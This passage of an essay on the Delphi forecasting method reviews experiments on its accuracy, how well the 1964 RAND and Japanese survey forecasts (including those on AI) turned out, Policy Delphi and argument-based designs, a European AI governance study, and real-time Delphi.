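Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods in one experiment. They assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and used each method with 11 groups. Every group answered ten questions about percentages. For example, students were told that 4.1 per cent of Americans were 65 or over in 1900 and were asked for the share in 2000.

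Some groups simply met and agreed on answers. Others used the nominal group technique, in which people write down estimates, discuss them face to face and then write final estimates alone. Members of the Delphi groups worked at separate computers for two rounds. Between the rounds they saw everyone's estimates and comments, along with the mean, median and standard deviation. The remaining groups traded in prediction markets, buying when they thought the current figure was too low and selling when they thought it too high.

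| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Meetings | 7.21 |

Delphi was the most accurate of the four methods and meetings the least, as eight researchers who knew the methods had expected, but the differences were not statistically significant overall. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two of the ten questions and never significantly less accurate.

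Participants in the Delphi and nominal groups, and in about half of the markets, gave their own estimates before any exchange, so Graefe and Armstrong could separate the effect of averaging from that of interaction. The Delphi result was more accurate than the individual first estimates on all ten questions. It was significantly more accurate than the average of those estimates on only three, with little difference on the other seven. Across all ten questions combined, Delphi was the only method significantly more accurate than the average first estimate.

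Some of that modest gain may come from using the median rather than from iteration. Graefe and Armstrong used the mean of the first estimates as their baseline but the median of the second-round estimates as the Delphi result, and wild guesses affect the median less. Comparing the medians of the two rounds would show how much of the gain came from iteration.

Participants' reactions also differed. People in the Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their group's answers. People in meetings were the least confident, although they rated their discussions as cooperative and effective. The nominal groups were the most satisfied with the process and about as accurate as the Delphi groups, so an organiser who can get everyone into one room might reasonably prefer nominal groups. Graefe and Armstrong list earlier experiments that support this choice: one from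 1973 in which nominal groups were more accurate than Delphi groups, and two later ones that found no difference.

Graefe's dissertation, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, adds a field experiment in which markets performed as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems. Such problems are closer to the work of most Delphi panels than questions about old census figures.

### From students to mixed panels

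The subjects in most of these experiments were students, and the questions had answers that could be looked up. Dalkey thought such questions resembled forecasting in the ways that mattered, because people did not know the answers but could estimate them from related things they knew. Brockhoff's study of bankers gives some reason to doubt this, because their skill on factual questions did not carry over to forecasts.

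Other findings clearly result from the quiz rather than the Delphi method. Dalkey's students were most accurate with about 30 seconds to answer and did worse with one or two minutes. He warned against applying this to harder questions, such as when a new technology will arrive. Graefe and Armstrong point out that laboratory experiments also make meetings look better than they would in practice, because a group of students has no boss whom the others are afraid to contradict.

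Most participants in these experiments had little to teach each other, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence on panels that mix disciplines. Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. Brockhoff conceded that his bankers, who all came from one field, had less to gain from sharing information than an interdisciplinary group would. Delphi may therefore help a panel of engineers, lawyers and economists more than these experiments suggest.

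By contrast, Dalkey and Shure reported that in RAND's experiments, a statistical average effectively combined the different information people held, even when they never exchanged it. If an engineer knows a fact that suggests an early date and a lawyer knows one that suggests a late date, the average of their estimates reflects both facts without either person hearing the other's.

Averaging works less well when the pieces of information add up. Suppose driverless taxis would take over in 2030 if nothing got in the way. A roboticist, a lawyer and an insurer each know of a different obstacle that will cause a five-year delay. All three forecast 2035, so the mean and median are 2035 and the interquartile range is zero. A facilitator who circulates only statistics will report perfect agreement, and nobody will have a reason to revise. If the three had read one another's reasons, and the delays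 followed one after another, they would all have said 2045.

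## Technology forecasts from Delphi panels compared with what happened

Researchers can check an answer to an almanac question the same day, but they must wait 36 years to check a 1964 forecast for the year 2000. Few people have gone back to check such old forecasts. Most of the available material comes from RAND's 1964 long-range study and the national surveys that Japan has run about every five years since 1971.

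### The 1964 forecasts

Most of the dates Gordon and Helmer reported are a panel's median estimate of the year by which an event had an even chance of happening. Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90 per cent sure the event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away, so a panel that gave an event an even chance of happening within 20 years would typically give it a 90 per cent chance within 36.

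If a panel judges well, about half of the events it forecasts should not yet have happened by their median dates, so an event that comes a few years late does not show that the panel judged badly. By their 90 per cent dates, about nine in ten events should have happened.

Gordon and Helmer printed most dates only as bars on a chart. The table shows seven events for which they also gave figures.

| Event | Median | Middle half of answers | What happened |
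|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Working by 1969 |
| Simple, cheap birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Pill on sale in the US from 1960, common by 1970 |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial plant by 2026 |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
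| Correcting some inherited defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear success reported in 2000 |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Not achieved |

Two of the three successful forecasts were for things that people were already building or selling in 1964. The third, gene therapy, is more impressive. Nobody could alter a human gene at the time, and the panel's median date was the year in which doctors in Paris reported restoring the immune systems of infants with an inherited disorder. Fusion is the clearest failure. Its 90 per cent date would have been about 2004 at the typical ratio.

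The space panel did well on projects that already had a budget, such as the Moon landing of 1969. But its forecasts for 1984 included a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and those for 2000 included a landing on Mars. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space specialists agreed closely about the next 15 years, and attributed this to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. That timetable depended on what Congress would pay for, and the specialists' agreement was poor evidence of future funding.

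The population panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. It expected the population to reach 8 billion around 2100. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own look back at the study, Bauman (2020) points out that the world already had 7.8 billion people by 2020.

Here it is easy to work out what a forecaster with no expertise would have said. The panel started from about 3.1 billion people in 1963, with 36 births and 19 deaths a year per thousand, which means growth of 1.7 per cent a year. If those rates had simply continued, the population t years later would have been

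3.1 × 1.017ᵗ billion

This extrapolation gives 5.8 billion people in 2000 and 8 billion in 2019. The world reached 8 billion in 2022, so the extrapolation was off by three years and the experts' forecast by nearly eighty. The experts correctly expected birth rates to fall, but they also expected a death rate of 10 to 17 per thousand in 2050, and the rate was below 9 by 2000. The extrapolation did well partly because birth and death rates fell together. Extended to 2100, it gives an implausible 31 billion.

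### Japan's national surveys

Each Japanese survey covers about the next 30 years. Over two rounds, experts rate the importance of several hundred topics, such as the development of an HIV vaccine, and estimate when each will be realised. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes the official review of the first five surveys. Twelve expert panels judged whether each topic had been realised fully, partly or not at all, and found that about 70 per cent had been realised at least partly.

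The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results as they stood about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Responses | Fully realised | Partly | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
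| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics fully realised fell from 28 per cent to 10, although the total including partly realised topics looks steady. Later surveys included more basic science, which may explain some of the fall. Most of the topics in the 70 per cent were only partly realised.

Topics in health, life science, the environment and security had high rates of at least partial realisation, while information technology had a high rate of full realisation. Transport and energy did worst. Yokoo reports that technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall, but cost was a major reason in energy, transport and space. Information technology forecasts often failed because a better alternative arrived first. The 1992 panel expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to reach almost every country by 2004, but by then people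 were using the internet instead.

The review did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because the reviewers often could not tell exactly when something had been realised. The 70 per cent figure is therefore little guide to timing, and for individual topics some forecast dates were much too early and others much too late. For more than three decades, panels predicted that a way to stop cancer spreading through the body was roughly 15 to 20 years away. The 1977 panel expected it by 1993, later panels moved the date to around 2000, then 2005, then 2010, and the ninth survey moved it to 2023, with general clinical use in 2032.

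Cloning, by contrast, came earlier than forecast. Just before scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the sixth survey's panel forecast that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which hides the views of a far-sighted minority. The 1971 panel had forecast that laboratory animals would be cloned this way in 2000, so a later panel with more knowledge was not necessarily more accurate.

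A second round would not have corrected errors of this size. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that repeating the tenth survey's questions delayed the forecast dates for about a fifth of the topics by two or three years.

### Why the score depends on the scorer

"Partly realised" is a very broad category. The reviewers identified 13 topics from the 1992 survey that had been realised more than five years early, all only partly. For one of these, the panel had expected that in 2016 cleaner energy and less trapping of heat in the atmosphere would help to balance the Earth's heat budget. The reviewers counted this as partly realised by the end of 2009, although greenhouse gases were still building up.

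The assessors could also be strict. They listed widely used electronic newspapers, forecast for 2001, as unrealised, apparently because the topic specified delivery by broadcast, although many people were reading newspapers online by then. Assessors who know the outcome have to decide whether a near miss counts, and the wording of an old topic seldom settles it. The 1964 study's forecast of personality drugs is hard to judge for the same reason. Antidepressants are common and socially accepted, but people disagree about whether they produce "specific changes in personality characteristics".

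Judges can disagree widely about how accurate forecasts were, as they did about those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which did not come from a Delphi panel. The futurist Hines reports that Kurzweil claimed to have been exactly right 78 per cent of the time, while the software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent. Kurzweil and Luu may have scored different sets of forecasts, but that would hardly explain the whole gap. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), a newer Japanese review, was meant to depend less on personal judgement. Its reviewers searched public sources for evidence that a topic had been realised, and surveyed experts only about topics that the reviewers could not settle objectively.

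Even a fair score means little without a baseline. A score of 70 per cent is remarkable for daring forecasts but poor for ones that any informed person would have made. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had no baseline when it scored 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast for the year 2000 without using Delphi. About 45 per cent came true, but nobody knows how many an ordinary expert of the 1960s would have got right. Kahn and Wiener were at least overconfident, because they had said that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts.

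Mullins compared 435 long-term forecasts, made by various methods, with a baseline of uninformed guessing. Every method beat the baseline, but trend analysis beat expert opinion, as it also did for the population forecast. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own predictions. The forecasts were too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

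Forecasts can also influence the outcomes they predict. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, call the Japanese survey a basic tool for planning research policy. Topics that panellists rated as less important were generally realised less often. This may be because the panellists judged well or because research funding followed their ratings.

One of the 1964 panellists worried that such a forecast would be circular. Gordon and Helmer answered with some simple mathematics. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after somebody announces that its probability is x. A consistent forecast is then a value for which

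f(x) = x

Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast attracts enough funding to add half a point to that chance. If a panel publishes a forecast of x, the chance becomes f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. The forecast and the chance are equal at 40 per cent, so the panel can honestly publish that figure. Scoring it is difficult because the panel would deserve credit for accuracy even though its own announcement produced half of the 40 per cent.

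### Dates for AI

The 1964 automation panel made its forecasts during the period of peak excitement about AI, which Open Philanthropy's history of AI forecasts (2016) places between 1956 and 1973. Gordon and Helmer listed events in order of median date, so an event printed without a median must have one between those of the nearest dated events on either side. The table compares four of the panel's forecasts, and one from Japan's 1977 survey, with what happened.

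| Forecast | Median date | What happened | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer search of legal information (1964) | 1974–1979 | Lexis, a commercial service, opened in 1973 | Slightly late |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar (1964) | 1974–1979 | Usually correct from the late 2010s | About 40 years early |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests (1964) | 1990 | Verbal tests by 2023 | At least 33 years early |
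| Automated highways and car autopilots (1964) | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis in some cities by 2026 | Early |
| Programming a computer by voice (1977) | 1996 | Practical by the mid-2020s | Nearly 30 years early |

Bauman counts automatic translation among the predictions that came true, but it arrived about forty years after the date the panel gave. The same panel expected automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the workforce before 1980, and nothing close to that happened. The panel in a 1970s Delphi study that Baudin (2020) quotes was similarly optimistic about factories, giving a median date of 1985 for complete plants run and optimised by a central computer.

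Gordon and Helmer changed the question behind the IQ forecast during the study. They first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and about a quarter of the panel said never. They then asked about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they explained that "understands" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

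That sort of test is much easier to score. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen estimated in *Scientific American* that ChatGPT had a verbal IQ of 155, based on parts of a standard adult test. ChatGPT could not yet read diagrams, but current models can. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models correctly answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions that people find easy, although most of the errors were visual. At the study's typical ratio, the panel's date for 90 per cent confidence in its machine would have been about 2011, which was still at least 12 years too early.

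The panel also moved away from the right answer as it converged. In the third round, the median was 1995 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, which includes 2023. In the fourth, the median was 1990 and the range ended in 2000. The clearer definition probably caused some of the narrowing, but the tighter range was not a sign of accuracy.

The Japanese reviewers attributed the failure of voice programming to "low needs", meaning too few people wanted it. People now describe the program they want, by typing or speaking, and an AI model writes it. Infobae (October 2026) reports one company's use of this in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Cars have also partly caught up with the forecasts. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week,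 though on ordinary streets and not on automated highways.

The ambitious dates for AI were decades too early, while the date for a simple search tool was about right. Most of these early dates come from one small panel, so they are weak evidence that Delphi panels in general expect AI too soon. Experts also became more cautious. Open Philanthropy found that few seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973.

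The 1992 Japanese survey also forecast that AI imitating the brain's process of thought would arrive in 2017. The reviewers considered this partly realised by 2009. Someone judging the forecast in 2026 might say it came true in 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, or might say it has still not come true because those models do not think as a brain does.

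## Delphi designs that look for disagreement

Some members of the Japanese panel that forecast cloned livestock for 2015 may have expected them much sooner, but the published median does not show their views. A few Delphi designs do report minority views. Their organisers ask who disagrees, about what and why, and treat disagreement as a finding. Most of these designs deal with policy, where panellists can disagree about what they want as well as what will happen.

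### Turoff's Policy Delphi

Murray Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 and published its design in 1970. He argues in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's collection that a policy issue has no experts, only "informed advocates and referees". An engineer can estimate how many accidents driverless taxis will cause, but if that estimate settled whether a city should license them, licensing would no longer be a policy issue. Turoff assumed that decision-makers want a panel to set out every option, with the best evidence for and against each, rather than decide for them. Some sponsors asked for a design that would make consensus unlikely.

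Suppose a city wants to know what to do about taxi drivers who lose their work to driverless taxis. A Policy Delphi on this question would go through the following steps:

1. The facilitator defines the issue and lists the obvious options, such as a tax on driverless rides that pays for retraining. Panellists add options of their own.
2. Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility.
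3. The facilitator identifies the options on which the ratings split and asks panellists for the reasons and assumptions behind their answers.
4. Panellists rate those reasons for importance and for confidence, meaning how sure they are that a reason is true.
5. Panellists see the results and rate the options again.

The full procedure takes five rounds. Most organisers manage with three or four, because they prepare the issue and the first options carefully and ask for reasons straight away.

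Each scale has four points with written definitions. "Definitely feasible", for example, means that an option needs no further research, faces no political obstacle and is acceptable to the public. Turoff left out a neutral point because neutral answers give little information about a policy dispute, though panellists may always decline to judge. Options that are desirable but not feasible, or the reverse, tend to provoke the most discussion, and panellists sometimes invent new options in response.

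The method is hard work for everyone involved. Turoff recommends a team of at least two people, who may need more than a month to write the first questionnaire. The written material typically grows five- to tenfold by the second round. Vicente Oliva counts fourteen crucial decisions in designing, running and interpreting such a study.

Later rounds matter because they draw out careful arguments, whether or not the panel converges. Turoff noticed that people with strong views at first assume that their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will correct them. They don't discover until the third round that the other side still thinks it has a case, and then they start to argue carefully. A panel can also begin in agreement and end in disagreement because its members realise that the issue is less simple than they thought, though a facilitator waiting for consensus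 would count this as a failure.

Two early studies show the difference that asking for reasons makes. In San Mateo County, California, about 80 people from many parts of the community voted on options for county government. The organisers did not explore the reasons for disagreements, so they learned where people agreed but had no way to deal with the disagreements. In a 1970 study of civil defence by RAND and the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, panellists circled "should" or "should not" in each statement and wrote the strongest arguments they could for the various sides. They received about seventy items and produced about eight times as much material.

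To find the options that divide groups of panellists, J. B. Schneider, who used the method for highway planning in Seattle, proposed a simple measure. The facilitator takes each group's average rating of an option and adds up the differences between every pair of groups, ignoring the sign. For three groups with averages m₁, m₂ and m₃, this gives

polarisation = |m₁ − m₂| + |m₁ − m₃| + |m₂ − m₃|

If engineers give the retraining tax an average of 2.0, lawyers 2.2 and drivers' representatives 3.8, its polarisation is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.6. If the averages for compulsory insurance are 3.4, 3.6 and 3.5, its polarisation is only 0.4, so the facilitator should ask about the tax first. The measure misses disagreement within a group. If half of every group answers 1 and the other half 4, all the averages are 2.5 and the polarisation is zero.

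### Doubting a fact and weighing it differently

The ratings of reasons are the most useful part of the design because they can help separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. In this invented example, engineers and drivers' representatives rate two arguments about the retraining tax from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

| Argument | Confidence: engineers | Confidence: drivers | Importance: engineers | Importance: drivers |
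|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tax will make driverless rides dearer than ordinary taxis | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Most older drivers who lose their jobs will never earn as much again | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Both groups think the first argument matters, but they disagree about whether it is true, which a study of fares might settle. They agree that the second argument is true but disagree about how much it should count, so no study of earnings will resolve their dispute. A median rating of the tax would hide both disagreements.

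The same ratings help to interpret convergence. If the drivers' confidence in the first argument rises after they read a study of fares, they have probably learned something. If the engineers rate older drivers' earnings as more important without giving a new reason, they may just have deferred to the rest of the panel.

The separation is never clean. An engineer may rate the second argument as unimportant because of his factual belief that few taxi drivers are old. A drivers' representative may doubt the first argument because it hurts her case. Turoff wrote that the method's usefulness for judging the consequences and acceptability of options probably depended on distinguishing uncertainty from self-interest. He thought this might take fairly sophisticated techniques, since people are not always aware of their own motives.

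### Clustering panellists by their answers

Petri Tapio, a Finnish futures researcher, looked for disagreement in numerical forecasts. For *Disaggregative policy Delphi* (Tapio, 2003), he asked representatives of interest groups about the future of Finnish transport. They saw 1970–1996 figures for gross domestic product, road traffic volume, and carbon dioxide emissions from that traffic. They then gave their organisations' estimates for 1997–2025, once for the future they thought probable and once for the one they preferred. They also explained why each future would come about and which policies would lead to it. The first round was a fairly open questionnaire and the second a fairly structured interview.

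Instead of averaging the answers, Tapio grouped them by cluster analysis, a statistical technique that puts similar cases together. One common form begins with every panellist as a separate cluster, merges the two that are closest, and repeats this until only a few clusters remain. If two panellists forecast changes in traffic of x₁ and x₂ and changes in emissions of y₁ and y₂, the distance between them is

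√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Six invented forecasts show what this adds to a median.

| Panellist | Change in traffic | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Road builder | +40% | +30% |
| Haulier | +44% | +34% |
| Car maker | +20% | −50% |
| Energy official | +24% | −46% |
| Environmental campaigner | −20% | −20% |
| Cycling campaigner | −16% | −16% |
| **Median** | +22% | −18% |

The forecasts fall into three pairs. The road builder and the haulier expect more traffic with much the same engines. The car maker and the energy official expect electric cars. The two campaigners expect people to drive less. The median forecasts are a 22 per cent rise in traffic and an 18 per cent fall in emissions, which together would require cars to emit about a third less per kilometre. Nobody on the panel expects a fall of that size. Four of the six expect emissions per kilometre to change little or not at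 all, and the other two expect them to fall by more than half.

Tapio acknowledged two problems. The first is that cluster analysis cannot determine how many clusters to use. If the facilitator in the example wants only two clusters, the next merger joins the electric-car pair with the campaigners. Their average is a future with almost unchanged traffic and a third less pollution, which nobody expects either. Tapio thought the analysis at least made the researcher's choice well argued, which is fair when the alternative is to pick scenarios by taste.

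The other, more serious problem is that panellists with similar numbers sometimes had quite different theories behind them, as the interviews showed. If the cycling campaigner expects less driving because cities will ban cars, and the environmental campaigner expects it because a recession will make people poorer, a cluster puts them together, although their disagreement about the cause matters to a transport minister. Tapio added the panellists' arguments to the clusters to form wider scenarios, which may help a reader spot such differences. In a later study of walking and cycling, Kiviluoto, Tapio and colleagues (2022) also combined cluster analysis with an analysis of what their 30 experts had written.

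### Arguments and dissent as results

Osmo Kuusi, another Finnish researcher, gave priority to panellists' reasons. In *Expertise in the Future Use of Generic Technologies* (1999), he developed what he called the Argument Delphi from three of his own technology studies, on household information services, biotechnology and materials. The book also critically examines the large national surveys of Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Austria. *Delphi variants*, a guide from the German university PH Schwäbisch Gmünd, describes the closely related argumentative Delphi as focusing on the reasoning behind panellists' standardised answers instead of on consensus.

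Panellists' arguments help planners see how a forecast should change when circumstances do. Suppose two panellists both expect driverless taxis to dominate by 2038. One thinks it will take that long because sensors are still too expensive, and the other because the courts are slow. If the price of sensors halves next year, only the first has a reason to name an earlier date. A planner who saw only the median of 2038 and the interquartile range of zero would not know this.

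The facilitator has to provoke arguments, since panellists who agree with a bland statement have little to write. *Argument Delphi as a research method*, a Finnish article on future leadership in health care, treats the choice of experts and the wording of the statements as critical to bringing out opposing views. These choices give the facilitator a good deal of influence. A provocative statement can reveal an existing dispute, but it can also create one that more careful wording would have avoided.

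Reading everyone's reasons takes time, and the large surveys of the 1970s to 2010s mostly fed back only statistics. *Argumentative Delphi Surveys* (Cuhls, 2023) describes an online version that can handle hundreds of participants. It was developed in Romania and later used on a large scale for the European Commission. Each statement comes with two or three initial arguments. Participants enter an estimate and must support it by choosing an existing argument or adding a new one, usually up to two or three. They see every argument and its vote count, most popular first, but not one another's estimates.

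Hiding the estimates keeps participants from being drawn toward the median, but the vote counts may sway them instead. An argument that gets a few early votes moves to the top of the list, where later participants are more likely to read and choose it. Cuhls warns that individual arguments can become dominant opinions once they are fed back, which is what Delphi was supposed to prevent. Showing the arguments in random order and hiding the counts until a participant has answered would reduce this risk.

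Steinert (2009), in *A dissensus based online Delphi approach*, built an online design for exploratory research around disagreement. Exploratory researchers do not yet know which questions deserve attention, and the spread of answers helps them choose. Suppose two questions both have a median of 2038, but answers to the first range from 2036 to 2040, while the second splits the panel between 2030 and 2046. A list sorted by spread, widest first, puts the second question at the top. Schmalz (2020) similarly advises that projections on which a panel splits may give valuable results. Before exploring a split, though, the facilitator should check that everyone understood the question in the same way.

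### A Policy Delphi on European AI governance

Ojanen and colleagues applied Turoff's idea to AI in a study published in December 2025. They tested their questions at an expert meeting in Brussels in October 2023. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire in April and May, and 19 answered the second in May and June. Only 12 answered both, so the study had 29 respondents, about one in seven of those invited.

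The first round had eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five policymakers and two people from industry. In the second round, which had one person from industry, 80 per cent of the answers rejected continued reliance on self-regulation by industry. A panel with more company staff might well have answered differently. Ojanen and colleagues accept that the mix of panellists may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation.

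In the first round, panellists rated the probability and desirability of eight statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the averages. The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and the EU's AI Office helps to enforce it.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| The EU creates new ways for citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.1 | 2.8 |
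| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become a core part of the EU's success | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| The AI Office becomes a powerful agency within five years | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Safety concerns severely restrict ever larger models | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies away | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.7 | 4.2 |

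Ojanen and colleagues conclude that panellists saw the policies they most wanted as among the least likely. Global governance is the main example. 86 per cent of the answers on its desirability were "desirable" or "very desirable", while 68 per cent of the answers on its probability were "neutral" or "unlikely". Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the idea of an AI race contributes to this gap between desirability and probability, because the desirable options could mean losing the race.

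The gap is real for global governance, which nearly all the panellists wanted, but "improbable" overstates their doubts that it would happen. The published percentages correspond to eight panellists who considered it unlikely or very unlikely, eight who were neutral and six who considered it likely or very likely. Turoff's scales, which have no neutral point, would have made the eight neutral panellists lean one way or decline to judge.

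The gap is also less general than it sounds. Across the eight statements, average desirability and average probability correlate at about −0.4, but without the last statement, on the pace of AI, they correlate at about +0.6. The panel clearly feared that governments would fall behind, but it did not consistently expect the opposite of what it wanted. Its average probability ratings for the policies it favoured were all close to neutral. The gap does not rule out desirability bias either, because the panellists who most wanted a treaty may still have rated it more likely than the others did.

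Ojanen and colleagues' panellists showed almost no agreement when they ranked five priorities for AI governance from 1 (most important) to 5, although the paper reports agreement that transparency, fairness and trustworthiness came first. That priority did have the best average rank, 2.8, but its interquartile range was 4, the widest possible. At least six of the 21 people who answered must therefore have ranked it first, and at least six must have ranked it last. The average ranks of all five priorities lay between 2.8 and 3.1, and Kendall's W, calculated from the published totals, is about 0.006, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

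This may be a deep disagreement about whether transparency matters, or some panellists may have read the scale backwards. On another question, where 5 meant "very important", some panellists rated each item separately and others ranked the items. The researchers left the answers to that question out of their analysis. Panellists also complained that ranking was difficult, so the second round had no ranking questions.

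The second round produced clearer results. Panellists considered enforcement the key to keeping the AI Act up to date, and 84 per cent rated sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as somewhat or very important. They placed less value on technology-neutral legal definitions. They were divided about a new international scientific body for AI, which had a median rating of 4 but an interquartile range of 3.

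Panellists gave similar estimates of how risky AI would be, but their written comments showed that some were thinking of harm to society in the near future and others of long-term threats to human existence. Similar numbers also stood for different views in Tapio's interviews.

### Whether it still counts as a Delphi

Linstone and Turoff's loose definition requires some feedback, some view of the group's judgment, some chance to revise and some anonymity. The European study had a little feedback, because the second questionnaire referred to general findings from the first. Panellists were anonymous to each other but not to the researchers. Nobody could revise an answer, because no question appeared twice.

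For Cuhls, an exercise is a Delphi only if participants can judge the same statement at least twice. Otherwise, it is a simple survey about the future. By this test, the European study is two linked surveys. It also omits steps in Turoff's procedure, since panellists wrote down reasons but did not rate one another's reasons or reconsider the options.

Ojanen and colleagues explain that the first round produced too much material to feed back in full, that they wanted new options instead of conformity, and that people who joined in the second round had no earlier answers to refine. These are good reasons for admitting newcomers, but they do not explain why nobody rated anything again. The 12 returning panellists could have reconsidered the most disputed statements, and the newcomers could have rated them for the first time after reading a summary.

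Because the study skipped this step, no panellist gave way to a median, and the answers are probably more independent than those of an ordinary final round. But the study cannot show whether policymakers would have changed their minds after reading the academics' reasons, and readers who see the word "Delphi" may assume that the policymakers had that chance. "Two-stage expert survey" would have been a more accurate name. McKenna warned in 1994, in a passage that Strasser quotes, that too much modification without rigour could threaten the method's validity.

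### Whether a map of disagreement is any use

Critics can reasonably object that a panel that produces a list of disputes hands the decision back to the official who commissioned it. Turoff thought that it should. In his view, one identifiable person ought to make each decision, and a Policy Delphi should only make sure that this person has seen all the options and the best information about them. This answers part of Sackman's complaint about responsibility, because the official cannot claim to have followed the panel's advice if the panel gave none.

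Different disputes call for different responses. The city in the invented example could pay for a study of fares, and its elected council could then decide how much weight to give older drivers' earnings. A median rating of the tax would have given the city an answer but not shown that half of the dispute was open to research.

The reply is weaker when nobody can settle the facts in time. No study will establish in advance whether governments will agree on global AI governance by 2030. A minister who has to plan for either outcome needs a probability, and a median with its range is more useful for that than a list of arguments. The experiments on accuracy do not show which kind of report leads to better decisions, because a map of disagreement contains no forecast to check.

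Mapping can also make a settled question look open. If the asbestos study's organisers had mapped their panel's disagreements, the industry's consultants could have raised doubts about the danger, and the map would have presented those doubts and the evidence from workers' deaths as two positions. Facilitators therefore have to check factual disputes against the evidence and report how many people hold each view and what interests they have.

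The European study shows that disagreement among panellists can be useful to officials but hard to interpret. On global governance, panellists agreed about the aim but differed about how likely it was to be achieved, so an official would learn more from asking them about obstacles than from arguing for treaties. On severe restrictions for large AI models, they differed about the aim: ten found the restrictions desirable, six were neutral and five found them undesirable. This looks like a dispute about values, but it may also reflect different estimates of risk. One panellist wrote that a focus on safety was insufficient because concentration of power was the major risk. Someone who says this may care more about power than about accidents, or may think accidents less likely. If the other panellists had rated that comment for confidence and importance, an official would have a better idea which.

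## Real-time Delphi and the studies of AGI governance

A real-time Delphi study has no rounds, because panellists answer on a website that updates the group's answer whenever somebody responds. They can revise every answer as often as they like until a deadline, whereas panellists in the European study of AI governance could not revise any. In 2023 a think tank used the real-time design to ask more than 200 people how the world should govern AGI.

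### A survey without rounds

Theodore Gordon, who had run RAND's 1964 study with Helmer, developed real-time Delphi with Adam Pease, who headed a small software company with a grant from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. This US military research agency wanted to collect judgments faster in tactical situations. Gordon and Pease (2006) illustrated the method in *RT Delphi* by prioritizing strategies against terrorism by a single deranged individual.

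In a later handbook chapter, Gordon describes how panellists open an online questionnaire, enter an answer and give a reason for it. The website then shows them the group's current average and everyone's reasons, and they can change their answer at once. If they log in again a minute or a day later, they see their old answer next to the group average, which may have changed. Many platforms also flag answers far from the group's. The study ends at the deadline, or when the facilitator is satisfied with the answers and closes the site. A small group with laptops in one room could finish in about 20 minutes.

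Platforms differ in what panellists see before they answer. IZT's *Real-Time Delphi*, a method guide from a German research institute, describes a version in which everyone can read the others' assessments from the beginning. *The Effect of Social Reputation on Retention* (Kloker, Straub and colleagues, 2018) reviews the published platforms and finds that only one group of researchers hid the feedback until a panellist had given a first answer. The paper recommends hiding feedback so that panellists form their own view first.

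Revision also depends on panellists choosing to return. A panellist who answers once and never returns has taken part in an ordinary survey, except that they may have seen other people's answers. Kloker and colleagues tried to encourage return visits in an experiment with 46 people, mainly students. Half used a version in which participants had invented user names and could label each other's arguments "good", "bad" or "helpful". These participants reported slightly more commitment to the survey but were not significantly more likely to return when invited ten days later.

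### Why the order of arrival matters

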